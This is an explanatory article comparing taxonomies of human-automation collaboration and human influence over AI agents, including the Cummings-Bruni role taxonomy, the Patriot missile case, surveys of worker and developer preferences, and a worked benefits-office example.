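The new labels can also mislead. At level 4, if the operator doesn't choose a task in time, the boats go ahead with their own proposal. This is management by exception, but the framework describes the human as "in the loop". Similarly, the design for dangerous actions has a mode called "human-approved execution", in which the boats act once the operator approves or a visible countdown runs out. If the operator is busy with another boat, the action can go ahead without the operator having looked at it.

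## The Cummings-Bruni taxonomy of three roles

The human-automation collaboration taxonomy rates three roles in a decision separately: keeping the process moving, producing possible solutions, and making the final choice. A person or a computer can fill each role, or they can share it. Bruni, Marquez and colleagues introduced it at a military research symposium in 2007, and *Collaborative Human–Automation Decision Making* (Cummings and Bruni, 2009) described the taxonomy in a handbook for engineers.

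Cummings and Bruni were interested in planning with limited resources, such as routing aircraft around a storm or sending out ambulances in a disaster. Suppose a dispatcher in a flood has 10 ambulances and 14 emergency calls. There are about 3.6 billion ways to assign each ambulance to a different call, so a computer is the obvious tool for finding the plan with the least driving. But the computer considers only the variables its designers gave it. If no one has entered that a bridge is under water, its best plan may send three ambulances across it. A dispatcher who knows about the bridge can correct the plan, and in an emergency it is often better to have a decent plan immediately than to wait ten minutes for an optimal one.

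Cummings and Bruni complain that the Sheridan-Verplank scale mainly ranks who has the authority to decide and only indirectly deals with who produces the solutions. Levels 2 to 4 cover how many options the computer offers, but no level covers the human and computer working on a plan together.

The complaint is weaker against some of the later scales. Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy has levels at which the human and the computer both generate options. Cummings and Bruni acknowledge this, but object that the taxonomy doesn't describe how the sharing works or let each part of the collaboration have its own level. The four-stage model gives each stage its own level, but its decision stage includes both thinking of a solution and choosing one, which Cummings and Bruni's taxonomy separates.

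### From data to action

The taxonomy is based on a model of how a decision gets made, which merges the analysis and decision stages of the four-stage model and then divides them more finely. In the flood, the steps would be:

1. **Data.** Sensors and callers supply the positions of the ambulances and the emergencies.
2. **Analysis.** Someone or something turns the data into pieces of a solution, for example that ambulance 4 can reach the school in six minutes. This step can include a request for more data.
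3. **First evaluation.** The dispatcher or the computer judges whether each piece is usable. Ambulance 4 may have run out of oxygen, in which case the analysis starts again without it.
4. **Feasible solutions.** The remaining pieces make up one or more complete plans.
5. **Selection.** After a second evaluation, the dispatcher or the computer picks one plan, or none.
6. **Veto.** Anyone with a veto can block the chosen plan, which sends the process back to the beginning.
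7. **Action.** If nobody blocks the plan, the ambulances leave.

The small choices in the third step can matter as much as the final choice. A dispatcher who rules out ambulance 4 changes every plan that follows, even if the computer then picks the plan.

### The roles and their levels

The generator produces the feasible solutions (steps 2 to 4). The role includes analysis that only helps someone else think of a solution, so a program that estimates driving times does part of the generator's work even if it never proposes a plan.

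The decider covers steps 5 and 6, picking the solution and using any veto.

The moderator keeps the process moving. It might start the process, ask for a choice that is holding things up, or make sure the decision comes in time. A screen that warns the dispatcher that two minutes are left and three calls have no ambulance is moderating, though it neither proposes nor picks a plan. The older scales barely cover this role. Cummings and Bruni find only a hint of it in the ten levels, in the step from level 4 to level 5.

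Each role has a level of collaboration from 2 to -2. The moderator and generator share one scale, and the decider has its own.

| Level | Moderator or generator | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The human | The human makes the final decision and the machine cannot veto it |
| 1 | Both, but mostly the human | Either can make the final decision, and only the human can veto it |
| 0 | Both equally | Either can make the final decision, and either can veto it |
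| -1 | Both, but mostly the machine | Either can make the final decision, and only the machine can veto it |
| -2 | The machine | The machine makes the final decision and the human cannot veto it |

The minus sign shows only direction and isn't a criticism of automation. Despite the name, a higher level of collaboration doesn't always mean more collaboration. Collaboration is greatest at 0 and least at the two ends, so a generator becomes more collaborative when it moves from 2 to 1 or from -2 to -1.

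Cummings and Bruni borrow their definition of collaboration from research on how people learn together. It requires partners to work on a problem at the same time and to share an understanding of it. The levels don't measure shared understanding, so a program that searches for plans using the dispatcher's criteria can be rated 0, the level for equally shared work, even if it doesn't understand what an ambulance is for.

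"Mostly" is also hard to measure. If the computer produces 50 plans and the dispatcher produces one, the computer did most of the generating. But if only the dispatcher's plan avoids the bridge, the dispatcher made the more important contribution, so two careful raters could give this system different levels.

The decider scale is more exact, but it combines two different powers, picking a solution and blocking one. If only the human or only the machine can pick, the other may or may not have a veto, which gives four arrangements. If either can pick, the veto may belong to both, only the human, only the machine, or neither, which gives four more. The wording of the five levels covers five of these eight arrangements.

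One of the missing three is a machine that makes every selection while a human holds a veto. Cummings and Bruni put this common design at level 1 because only the human can veto. By the same reasoning, the safety equipment that Fitts recommended for air traffic control would be at level -1, because the controller selects every course and only the machine can block one. That rating makes the machine look dominant, although it would not intervene on most days. Still, the taxonomy has a place for a machine's veto, which the ten levels don't.

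A newer scale handles both cases more neatly. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025), a taxonomy for organising work with generative AI, first separates decisions made by the human from those made by the AI. It then ranks the other's involvement, from having to approve the decision, to being able to veto it, to watching it or being able to ask about it. This scale treats the safety equipment case as a human decision with a machine veto. But a choice that either could make doesn't fit neatly, because the scale bases its ranking on which of them decides.

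In the Cummings-Bruni taxonomy, neither party can override the other's veto, which can cause a deadlock at level 0. If the dispatcher vetoes every plan that uses the bridge, and the computer vetoes every plan that takes more than 30 minutes, the ambulances may never leave. The system then needs a moderator that can notice the problem and get the dispatcher or the computer to relax a limit.

### Two systems as triples

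The three levels form one of 125 possible triples, in the order moderator, generator, decider. For example, Cummings and Bruni rate a tool for planning the route of a military mission (2, 1, 2). The operator chooses the start, the destination and every point in between, steering around hazards and restricted zones. The computer makes sure that the route doesn't need too much fuel and warns the operator if the route enters a restricted zone.

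The operator runs the process, so the moderator role is rated 2. The computer's checks help slightly to produce the route, so the generator role is rated 1. The decider role is rated 2 because the operator makes the final decision. If the software refused to accept a route with too little fuel, it would have a veto, and the decider role could no longer be rated 2.

Cummings and Bruni's other example is the Patriot missile system, which they rate (-2, -2, 1). The computer detects a target, works out what to do and presents the operator with one solution. It then fires unless the operator vetoes the launch within about 15 seconds.

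The Patriot is at level 6 on the ten-level scale. So is a dispatch program that spends an hour working out a plan with the dispatcher and then sends the ambulances unless the dispatcher cancels. If the program and the dispatcher share the first two roles equally, the program is at (0, 0, 1). Both operators have the same veto, but the dispatcher knows how the plan was made and which parts of it are doubtful, while the Patriot's operator learns of the problem only after the computer has solved it.

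The last number in the Patriot's triple puts the human's authority above the machine's, but the system still killed three NATO airmen by mistake. According to Cummings and Bruni, the operators couldn't work out in 15 seconds that the targets were friendly aircraft and not enemy missiles. They had formal control over each launch but very little effective control. The two -2s help to explain this, but the triple doesn't include the time limit, so a Patriot that gave its operators 15 minutes would also be rated (-2, -2, 1).

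Cummings and Bruni propose raising the decider to 2, so that only a human could order a launch, and having the operator and the computer share more of the work of producing the solution, because the computer's recommendations are not always right. They would leave the moderator at -2, because a person would not have time to manage the process.

The change to the decider replaces management by exception with management by consent, so it matters only when the operator is unsure and does nothing. An operator who is wrongly convinced that a friendly aircraft is a missile will allow the launch under either design. If the target is a real missile, hesitation may be deadly under the new design because the system no longer launches by default.

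Sharing the generator role could help in more of these cases, since an operator involved from the start is less likely to be unsure or wrongly convinced. But it takes time, which the operators lacked. An operator might contribute before an attack, for example by marking the routes friendly aircraft will use, and the computer could then take those routes into account when a target appears.

Cummings and Bruni don't think people should always have the final decision. They suggest that some urgent and dangerous work, such as running a nuclear power station, may need a system at (-2, -2, -2). But after the Patriot's mistakes, they ask whether anyone could make such a system safe.

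### The missile-planning experiment

Cummings and Bruni used the taxonomy to compare three interfaces for planning strikes with Tomahawk cruise missiles. The operator had to match a set of missions with the missiles available on ships and submarines. Some matches were impossible, and some of the possible ones were better than others. In a later version of the task, for example, each mission needed a missile with the right warhead and navigation equipment. The operator also had to favour important missions, missiles likely to hit, and ships that would soon return to port.

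| | Interface 1 | Interface 2 | Interface 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 0, 2) | (2, -1, 2) |
| Display | Tables of raw data | Tables of raw data | Graphics only |
| Who finds the matches | The operator, with help such as sorting and warnings about incompatible pairs | The operator, the computer or both | Mostly the computer |
| Control over the computer's search | None, as there is no automatic search | The operator chooses and ranks the criteria | The operator chooses from a smaller set of criteria |

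Interfaces 2 and 3 had a button called Automatch, which started the computer's search. On interface 2, the operator could keep the result, change it by hand, or search again with different criteria. On interface 3, the operator could only examine how sensitive the finished solution was to changes.

Twenty US Navy personnel who would use such a tool in their jobs tested the interfaces. They performed best with interfaces 1 and 2, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant (p = 0.119). They performed significantly worse with interface 3 than with interface 1 (p = 0.011) or interface 2 (p = 0.031). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the interfaces were equally good.

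Cummings and Bruni conclude that interface 3 did worse because of its generator level, since the other two levels were the same on all three interfaces. People did well when they led the search for solutions or shared it equally, and struggled when the computer led.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because interface 3 also replaced the tables with graphics. An operator who doubted one of the computer's matches on interface 2 could look up the missile's details, which would have been harder or impossible on interface 3. Poor graphics could have caused the bad results even if the computer's share of the work made no difference. Cummings and Bruni mention that the visual design and people's trust in the computer probably had some effect, but still attribute the result to the generator.

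Later work on nuclear power stations supports separating the level of automation from the design of the display. In *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015) list them as separate influences on how well people work with machines. They argue that a good display can offset some of the harm from a high level of automation, for example by making the automation easy to monitor.

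Two more interfaces would have helped to separate the explanations, one combining the tables with the smaller set of criteria and the other combining the graphics with the full set. The likely cause would be the display if both graphical interfaces did badly, or the generator if both interfaces with fewer criteria did. The separation still wouldn't be perfect, because hiding the raw data also prevents the operator from analysing it, and analysis is part of the generator's role.

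The statistics also leave room for doubt. With only 20 people, a p-value of 0.119 doesn't show that interfaces 1 and 2 were equally good, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Making three comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. A common correction lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017. If the p-values don't already include such a correction, the difference between interfaces 1 and 3 is still significant, but the difference between interfaces 2 and 3, which both had Automatch, is not.

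The experiment shows that these officers planned worse with one tool that left most of the searching to the computer. A human was fully in charge of the other two roles throughout, so the experiment provides no evidence about them and can't show whether the proposed changes to the Patriot's decider would work.

### No interface was best at everything

Cummings and Bruni (2010) also compared three forms of collaboration on a military planning task, this time using several measures of success, and found that none was clearly dominant. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If one interface produces plans that score 90 out of 100 but exhausts the operator, and another produces plans that score 80 with half the effort, neither dominates. A navy might prefer the first for a single carefully planned strike and the second for a twelve-hour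 shift.

This is compatible with the earlier result, since an interface can perform worst and still have other advantages. But it weakens the case for never letting the computer lead the search for solutions, which an engineer might infer from the 2009 results alone. The 2010 paper instead recommends weighing advantages and disadvantages, including the operator's workload, overall mission performance, and how well the system fits its intended design.

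The best arrangement may also depend on how much time people have. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested an interface much like interface 2 on 18 people, mostly MIT students, and analysed the results of 16. Each participant did two five-minute planning tasks. In one, new orders reversed the priorities of all the missions after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to make a new plan.

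The odds of using Automatch more often were about twice as high in the task with the new orders (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Performance didn't change significantly, either because the pressure was too mild to matter or because the extra help from the computer made up for it.

People also used the same interface in very different ways. Some refused to use Automatch, because the researchers had told them that its solutions would be correct but probably not optimal, and they thought they could do better by hand. The participant who did best under pressure trusted it, and after the new orders arrived, ran Automatch and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles.

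If the interface is at (2, 0, 2), like interface 2, that triple fits neither group well, because the people who worked by hand did nearly all the generating and the winner did very little. The triple describes how the interface allows people to divide the work, and they may divide it quite differently in practice. This also affects the experiment with the Navy personnel, since anyone who never pressed Automatch on interface 2 was in effect using interface 1. That could be one reason why the two interfaces had similar results.

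Several participants later told Boussemart and colleagues that they should have used Automatch when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The weak point seems to be the moderator role, since the human was in full charge of the process. A simple message suggesting a new search might have helped more than a better search algorithm.

Cummings and Bruni similarly suggest that, for interface 3, it may be better to "increase" the moderator's level than to lower the generator's. But the moderator was already at 2, the top of the scale. They presumably meant that the computer should do some of the moderating, which is a decrease on their scale.

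### What the triples leave out

Cummings and Bruni call the taxonomy descriptive, not prescriptive. It can help an engineer find the likely source of a problem in an existing system, but it can't predict which triple will work best in a new one. Their advice on the Patriot therefore has to depend on other knowledge, such as how quickly people can identify an aircraft, and the triple only shows where to apply that knowledge.

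They also list several things that the taxonomy ignores, including communication delays, the kind of information people receive, and how transparent the automation is. Two programs with the same triple can differ in transparency. Suppose both recommend sending three ambulances over the flooded bridge, but one displays the route and the assumption that all bridges are open, while the other displays only the ambulance numbers and arrival times. The dispatcher is much more likely to catch the mistake with the first. Oxstrand and colleagues recommend that nuclear plant operators be able to see how the automation processes information and to direct its work.

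A single triple also can't describe systems that take on more of the work when the operator gets busy and return it later. A dispatch program might be at (2, 1, 2) on a quiet morning and at (-2, -1, 2) during the flood. An engineer could write down a triple for each situation, but would also need to record what triggers the switch and whether the dispatcher can refuse it. A dispatcher who doesn't notice the switch may wait for a prompt from the computer while the computer waits for the dispatcher's decision.

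The taxonomy also doesn't show how much each role matters. Moving the generator from 0 to -1 may do more or less harm than moving the moderator from 2 to -2, and this may differ between a power station and an ambulance service. Cummings and Bruni, whose own experiment covered 3 of the 125 triples, call for research on whether some triples consistently do badly.

They also ask how working with a machine affects operators' sense of responsibility. Giving a machine more authority can make operators feel less accountable. Closer collaboration might reverse this, because a dispatcher who has helped to build a plan may feel that it is theirs. It could also make dispatchers feel less accountable if they come to see their part as a small adjustment to the computer's work. Cummings and Bruni found very little research on this in 2009, and a level of 0 for the generator is consistent with either outcome.

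## Scales that rank how much influence the human keeps

Some scales rank how much the person still contributes rather than how much the machine does. Suppose a translation agency uses software that drafts every document. A scale of human influence rates the translator, who might rewrite the draft, answer an occasional question about terminology, or only watch. A scale of automation would instead rate how much the software does, for example whether it only writes the draft or also sends it to the client.

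You can't work out either rating from the other, even though the translator has to do whatever the software doesn't, because the two don't divide a fixed amount of influence between them. If the translator throws away the software's bad draft and starts again, both have translated the whole document. If the agency lets translators choose their documents, they gain influence while the software does the same work as before.

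Repeated searches found no source that sets out the Hood scale, another scale said to start from the human's influence.

### Influence over who does which job

Tausch, Kluge and Adolph (2020), in *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction*, give the example of a factory worker and a robot building electrical switchgear in a shared workspace. Only the robot can lift the heaviest parts, and only the worker can fix small signs to loose cables. Either can do many of the other jobs, so someone or something has to decide which of them does each one.

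Tausch and colleagues place job allocation on a continuum from the worker allocating every job to a computer doing so, with shared decisions anywhere in between. They considered using the ten levels of the Sheridan-Verplank scale, which are well established and could describe the same range. But they found them not fully suitable for designing the process from a human point of view, because the levels focus on the automation. They also noted that there don't have to be ten levels, and that different functions can have different levels. They mention the Cummings-Bruni levels as an alternative.

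The switchgear worker is close to the human end of the scale. They choose their own jobs, can take one back if the robot does it badly, and can hand one over when their hands get tired. But if they give the robot no instruction, it eventually picks its next job itself.

This continuum rates the worker's influence over how work is allocated, which is not the decision most automation scales rate. A worker who freely gives every job to the robot has full influence over the allocation, even though production is highly automated, while one who does everything by hand in an order set by a computer has no influence over it.

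Tausch and colleagues also distinguish decision control, which is responsibility for the decision, from process control, which is the chance to express an opinion about it. A worker who can tell the computer that a job hurts their hands has some process control even if the computer allocates all the work. Tausch and colleagues cite research that found people consider an unfavourable decision fairer if they had a say beforehand. The ten levels don't capture process control, since a computer that considers the worker's opinion before acting can be at the same level as one that doesn't.

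Workers may not always want more influence, because allocating jobs takes mental effort. In one experiment that Tausch and colleagues describe, teams worked significantly faster when the robot allocated the jobs. In another, people could be more satisfied when an autonomous system did the planning, though the higher productivity may have been what they liked. Tausch and colleagues present their own model as a hypothesis for research, so it is too early to say which point on the continuum is best for workers.

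It's also unclear who gains the influence a worker loses. The computer sets limits on the allocation that reflect what management wants, such as lower costs, so a worker near the machine end of the scale may have lost influence to their employer through the robot.

### The Human Agency Scale

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Human Agency Scale, which ranks office tasks by how much human involvement they need when done with AI agents, programs that can plan a task and carry it out with other software. The researchers designed it to complement "AI-first" scales such as the SAE levels, an engineering standard that ranks cars by how much of the driving they automate.

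| Level | Human involvement |
|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task alone |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best |
| H3 | The human and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task successfully |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement |

Shao and colleagues consider tasks at H1 and H2 suitable for automation and tasks at H3 to H5 suitable for augmentation, in which AI helps a person do the work. They stress that a higher level isn't inherently better.

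The scale has no level for a person who works without AI. It also doesn't show who makes the final decision. One agent might wait for a clerk to type in a password, and another might wait for a manager to decide whether to grant a loan. Both need human input to succeed, so both could be at H4, but only the manager has much influence over the result.

Shao and colleagues used the scale in a survey of US workers between January and May 2025. They took tasks from the Labor Department's database of occupations, keeping those that people do on a computer at least once a month. The final data covered 844 tasks, 104 occupations and 1,500 workers, who rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. Each worker first talked about their work in a short recorded interview. They then considered features of each task, such as how much expertise it takes, before choosing a level. For the same scale, 52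 AI experts judged which level was feasible with current technology.

H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about a quarter. Editors were the only occupation whose workers mostly chose H5. The experts mostly chose H1 for 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

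Workers rated how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", but Shao and colleagues interpret the ratings as the level of agency workers want. An accountant who would love to be rid of a task should still answer H5 if they expect an AI to do it badly, and one who enjoys the task should answer H1 if they know that an AI does it well. Some of the gap between workers and experts may therefore come from different beliefs about what AI can do.

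The interviews make this more plausible. Among the 28% of workers who expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI, 45% didn't trust its accuracy or reliability, while 23% feared losing their jobs. Workers also weren't opposed to automation in general. When asked separately how much they would want an AI to do the whole task for them, they gave an average answer above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks.

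The experts' ratings are also uncertain. Their agreement on the scale, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A one-level difference between the workers and the experts on a single task therefore means little.

The ratings also describe the AI of early 2025. A task can drop from H5 to H1 because a better model comes out, even if nobody changes how the work is organised. On the Sheridan-Verplank scale, a new model that still waits for approval stays at the same level however good its suggestions are.

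The 2025 survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* adopts the scale with new labels. It calls H5 "Human-Driven", which suggests that the person leads, although H5 originally meant only that the agent can't manage without them. The survey also describes the scale as measuring the "desired or required" level of involvement. The desired and required levels can be very different, as they are for the accountant who enjoys a task that an AI does well.

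### User roles for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role they leave for the user. The table, loosely based on an example in the paper, applies the five roles to a request for research on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on demand | Chooses the reports to read and asks the agent to summarise them |
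| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | Analyses the data while the agent reads the reports |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Tells the agent which topics to explore further |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent needs help or permission | Decides whether the agent may buy access to a report |
| 5 | Observer | Monitors | Watches the agent's progress |

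The step from level 2 (collaborator) to level 3 (consultant) has no equivalent among the ten levels. A collaborator can edit the agent's work directly or take it over at any time, while a consultant may only be able to pause the agent and send it messages. If the agent gets a figure wrong, the collaborator can correct it, but the consultant has to ask the agent for a correction, which it may not make properly.

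Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. In their example, they keep the model, tools and request the same and change only the user's role. A very capable agent could be at level 1 because its developer made it wait for instructions, and a simple one could be at level 5 because it does routine calculations in the background. This avoids the main difficulty with the Human Agency Scale, whose levels can change whenever AI improves.

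A system can be at a low level even when no human is directing it, because Feng and colleagues count other AI systems as possible users. In one of their examples, a person puts a medical question to a chatbot, which then consults a specialised medical agent. The chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the chatbot directed every step, the medical agent would be at level 1, even though the person had only asked the question.

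The approver's role is also open to interpretation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, describes an approver as someone the agent needs only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five roles to help rate the risk of a company's own agents, describes an approver as someone who gives permission in specified risky situations. An agent that rarely gets stuck would rarely consult the first kind of approver, however dangerous its actions were. The difference matters for ARC because it requires stricter controls at higher levels.

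*Defining AI Agents* also includes a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role instead of the user's. "Consultant" is level 2 on that scale and level 3 on Feng's, and "collaborator" is the reverse. On the 2023 scale, the consultant is an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, whereas on Feng's it is a person who advises an agent that is already leading the work. Calling a product "consultant level" is therefore ambiguous unless the description specifies whether the consultant is the AI or the user.

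### Where software developers draw the line

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, studied how much autonomy professional developers at Microsoft would accept from AI. They adapted a five-level scale of automation that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| L1. None | The developer does everything |
| L2. Decision support | The AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work |
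| L3. Consensual | The AI can do the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves |
| L4. Monitored | The AI decides and acts, and the developer can veto |
| L5. Full automation | The AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement |

L3 is management by consent, and L4 is roughly management by exception. The levels are ordinary levels of automation, but the study belongs in this group because Choudhuri and colleagues used them to record the limits people set rather than what a machine does.

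The researchers emailed 8,000 developers and kept 448 of the 1,193 responses they received. Developers said where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers split the answers into 1,535 responses about particular tasks. Three AI models then assigned each response to the highest level the developer would accept, following fixed rules and settling disagreements by majority vote. Two researchers checked the answers of 67 developers and agreed closely with the models.

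The median was L3. In 74% of responses, developers wanted at least the right to approve the AI's work before it took effect, while 10% accepted L4 and 16% accepted L5. The median was L2 for design and planning, and for a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication. One developer wrote that "Mentoring and onboarding shouldn't be done by an AI."

The researchers compared these kinds of work with ordinary development, such as coding and fixing bugs. They estimated that a developer with a 50% chance of accepting a certain level or higher for coding would have about a 25% chance of doing so for the mentoring group, 30% for design and planning, and 63% for testing, code review and security. Developers were more willing to delegate testing partly because they saw AI as an extra safeguard, but most still wanted to approve the results.

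Choudhuri and colleagues also looked at what predicted whether a developer would let AI do the work (a move from L2 to L3) or let it decide without approval (a move from L3 to L4). An odds ratio above 1 means developers with a higher score were more likely to make the move, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictor | Letting AI do the work | Letting AI decide |
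|---|---|---|
| Feeling accountable for the task | 0.82 (0.70–0.98) | 0.91 (0.76–1.09) |
| Identifying with the task | 0.89 (0.74–1.07) | 0.78 (0.64–0.95) |
| Finding the task demanding | 0.97 (0.83–1.14) | 1.20 (1.05–1.42) |
| Experience with AI | 1.27 (1.00–1.61) | 1.29 (1.01–1.65) |
| Tolerance for risk | 1.40 (1.00–1.96) | 1.46 (1.03–2.07) |

How valuable the task was, years of software experience and enthusiasm for technology did not clearly predict either choice.

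Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that accountability influences the first boundary, while identity and demand influence the second, but the evidence for this division is weak. Accountability is statistically significant only at the first boundary and identity only at the second, but the intervals for the two boundaries overlap for every predictor. The estimates for AI experience are almost identical at the two boundaries, although only one is significant. The data are equally consistent with accountability and identity making developers somewhat more cautious at both boundaries.

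Together, all the predictors of the accepted level, including the type of work, explain only about 7% of the variation. Lasting differences between developers that the survey didn't measure explain another 42%. Knowing how accountable a developer feels for a task is therefore not enough to tell a manager how much autonomy the developer would accept.

The researchers' filtering of answers may also have affected the split between levels. They excluded 412 developers, nearly half of those who had passed the other checks, for answers without substance, such as "n/a" or "nil". A developer who wrote "nil" when asked what AI should *not* handle could have meant that they had no objections, so the filter may have removed some of the people most willing to delegate.

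Other answers may have received too high a level. One developer who wanted AI to build tests from a manager's description and "handle" them counts as L5, but may have assumed they could still cancel a bad test. People seldom mention a veto unless asked about one. This could explain why L5 was more common than L4, and it makes the 74% more reliable than the split above it.

The developers worked for one company that encourages AI use, so the results may not apply elsewhere. They also reported what they would accept, which may differ from what they do when an agent asks for permission many times a day.

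### Letting coding agents act without approval

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a study of people who use its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent take every action without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users gave it more autonomy as they gained experience.

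Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which changed both how they used their influence and how much of it they used.

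It has since become harder to infer what users want from how often they approve actions, because someone who lets the agent act without approval may have chosen to or may never have changed the default setting. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on most of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. In October, Anthropic said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

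The new default and the Microsoft study, in which most responses stopped at L3, deal with approval of different things, so they need not conflict. A developer can let an agent run 200 commands without asking and then read every line of the finished code before using it. That is L4 or higher for the commands and L3 for the code. Sheridan and Verplank avoided this problem by rating one small step at a time, and questions about how much autonomy people would accept need to be just as specific.

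With auto mode, more human influence may also not mean more safety. Anthropic reports that in its tests the automated check caught more dangerous commands than people who reviewed the commands themselves. If so, users who switch back to approving everything gain influence over each command but may let more dangerous ones through. A scale of human influence doesn't measure that risk.

### Old scales reversed, or something new

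Some scales of human influence are nearly the older automation scales in reverse. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* shows this explicitly, since its 20 types of arrangement follow the same steps whether the human or the AI makes the decision. Feng's operator and observer also correspond to the two ends of an ordinary automation scale, but the levels are named after the user's role instead of the machine's.

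*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) gives each of its autonomy levels a role for the human in decisions and a matching range on the Sheridan-Verplank scale. The match is approximate, partly because the metamodel covers four kinds of authority: carrying out a task, splitting it into parts, starting it, and changing how people and agents work together. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels don't cover the last of these. An agent that needs approval for every line of code but can reassign a colleague's work to another agent would look tightly controlled on their scale.

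A reversed scale also leaves out whatever the original left out. *Humanwashing* (2026), which examines claims about human involvement in AI, argues that the older levels differ mostly in sequence and initiative, such as whether the machine's suggestion comes first and whether the machine waits for an instruction. It lists other features that affect oversight, including how far the human and the machine have the same information. Suppose two doctors each approve an AI's diagnosis before it goes on a patient's record. One has examined the patient, and the other has read only the AI's summary. Both count as approvers, but the doctor who examined the patient is far more likely to notice a mistake.

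Two of the scales measure something new. The continuum of worker influence measures who allocates the work, and the Human Agency Scale measures what a task needs from a person, whatever authority that person has. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, depart furthest from the older scales. They object to the terms "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", which they trace to military control engineering in the 1950s, when engineers wanted the human part of a weapons system to behave as simply and predictably as an amplifier. Anderson and Fort argue that the terms are a poor basis for ethics because they still measure how dispensable people are.

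Their alternative rates a person's part in the community that creates a technology. It has three ratings, each from 1 to 3:

- **Inclusion** runs from someone whom anybody could replace to someone whose particular skills and circumstances shape the technology.
- **Guidance** runs from a tester, whose use of the system the developers merely record, to a designer.
- **Persistence** runs from a brief contribution to one that carries over into other projects.

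Anderson and Fort apply this to a safety driver who can stop a self-driving car by pressing a red button. The driver is "in command" in the usual language of oversight, but scores only 1 for inclusion and 1 for guidance, because they had almost no part in deciding how the car would drive. An engineer who helped write the driving software would score 2 for inclusion and 2 or 3 for each of the others. The engineer has more influence over how thousands of cars behave, but only the safety driver can stop a car that is heading for a pedestrian.

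## The same decision placed on each scale

The scales are easier to compare when they all rate the same decision. In this invented example, a benefits office receives 300 claims a day, and one officer decides which to investigate. An investigation starts with a letter asking the claimant for documents. For each claim, software collects payroll and address records and calculates a risk score from 0 to 100. The officer can see which records the software used but can't change the selection or see the formula.

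The office could use the software in four ways:

- In the score version, the officer opens each claim, sees the score, decides whether to investigate, and writes and sends any letter.
- In the draft version, the software brings up each claim with a finished decision and any letter. It sends the letter once the officer signs.
- In the one-day version, the software makes the same decisions but sends each letter after one working day unless the officer objects. The letter then spends a few minutes in a print queue, where the officer can still pull it out.
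- In the selective version, the software sends letters immediately and later reports only the decisions it selects, such as those based on unusual records.

The table rates one decision, whether to investigate a claim. The third column uses the six levels that *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (Ruscio, Metge and colleagues, 2024) describes for each of the four stages, from 0 (no support) to 5 (fully automatic). The last column uses four "levels of autonomy" from *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications. The levels' names actually describe the human's position.

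| Version | Ten levels | Acquire, analyse, select, carry out | Moderator, generator, decider | Human's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | None (between 1 and 2) | 4, 5, 0, 0 | (2, 1, 2) | Human control |
| Draft | 5 | 4, 5, 2, 2 | (-1, -2, 2) | In the loop |
| One-day | 6 | 4, 5, 3, 4 | (-2, -2, 1) | On the loop |
| Selective | 9 | 4, 5, 4 or 5, 5 | (-2, -2, -2) | On or out of the loop |

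### The ten levels

The bare score falls into the gap between levels 1 and 2 that the writer on Smart Data Collective noticed, because a score of 82 isn't a course of action the officer could choose. If a manager told the officer to investigate every claim above 80, the score would become a recommendation and the version would move to level 4, although the software hadn't changed.

The draft version is at level 5 because the software sends the letter once the officer approves it. If the officer had to send it, the version would be at level 4.

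The one-day version is at level 6 because the letter goes out if the officer does nothing. The officer has 300 decisions to check in a working day of seven and a half hours, which leaves 90 seconds for each. The version therefore fits the condensed wording of level 6, in which the human has a restricted time to veto, better than the original wording, in which the human has plenty of time.

The selective version is at level 9 because the computer decides what to report. But if the officer can look up any letter in the claimant's file, the version also matches level 8, where the computer informs the human if asked. The list has no rule for choosing between the two.

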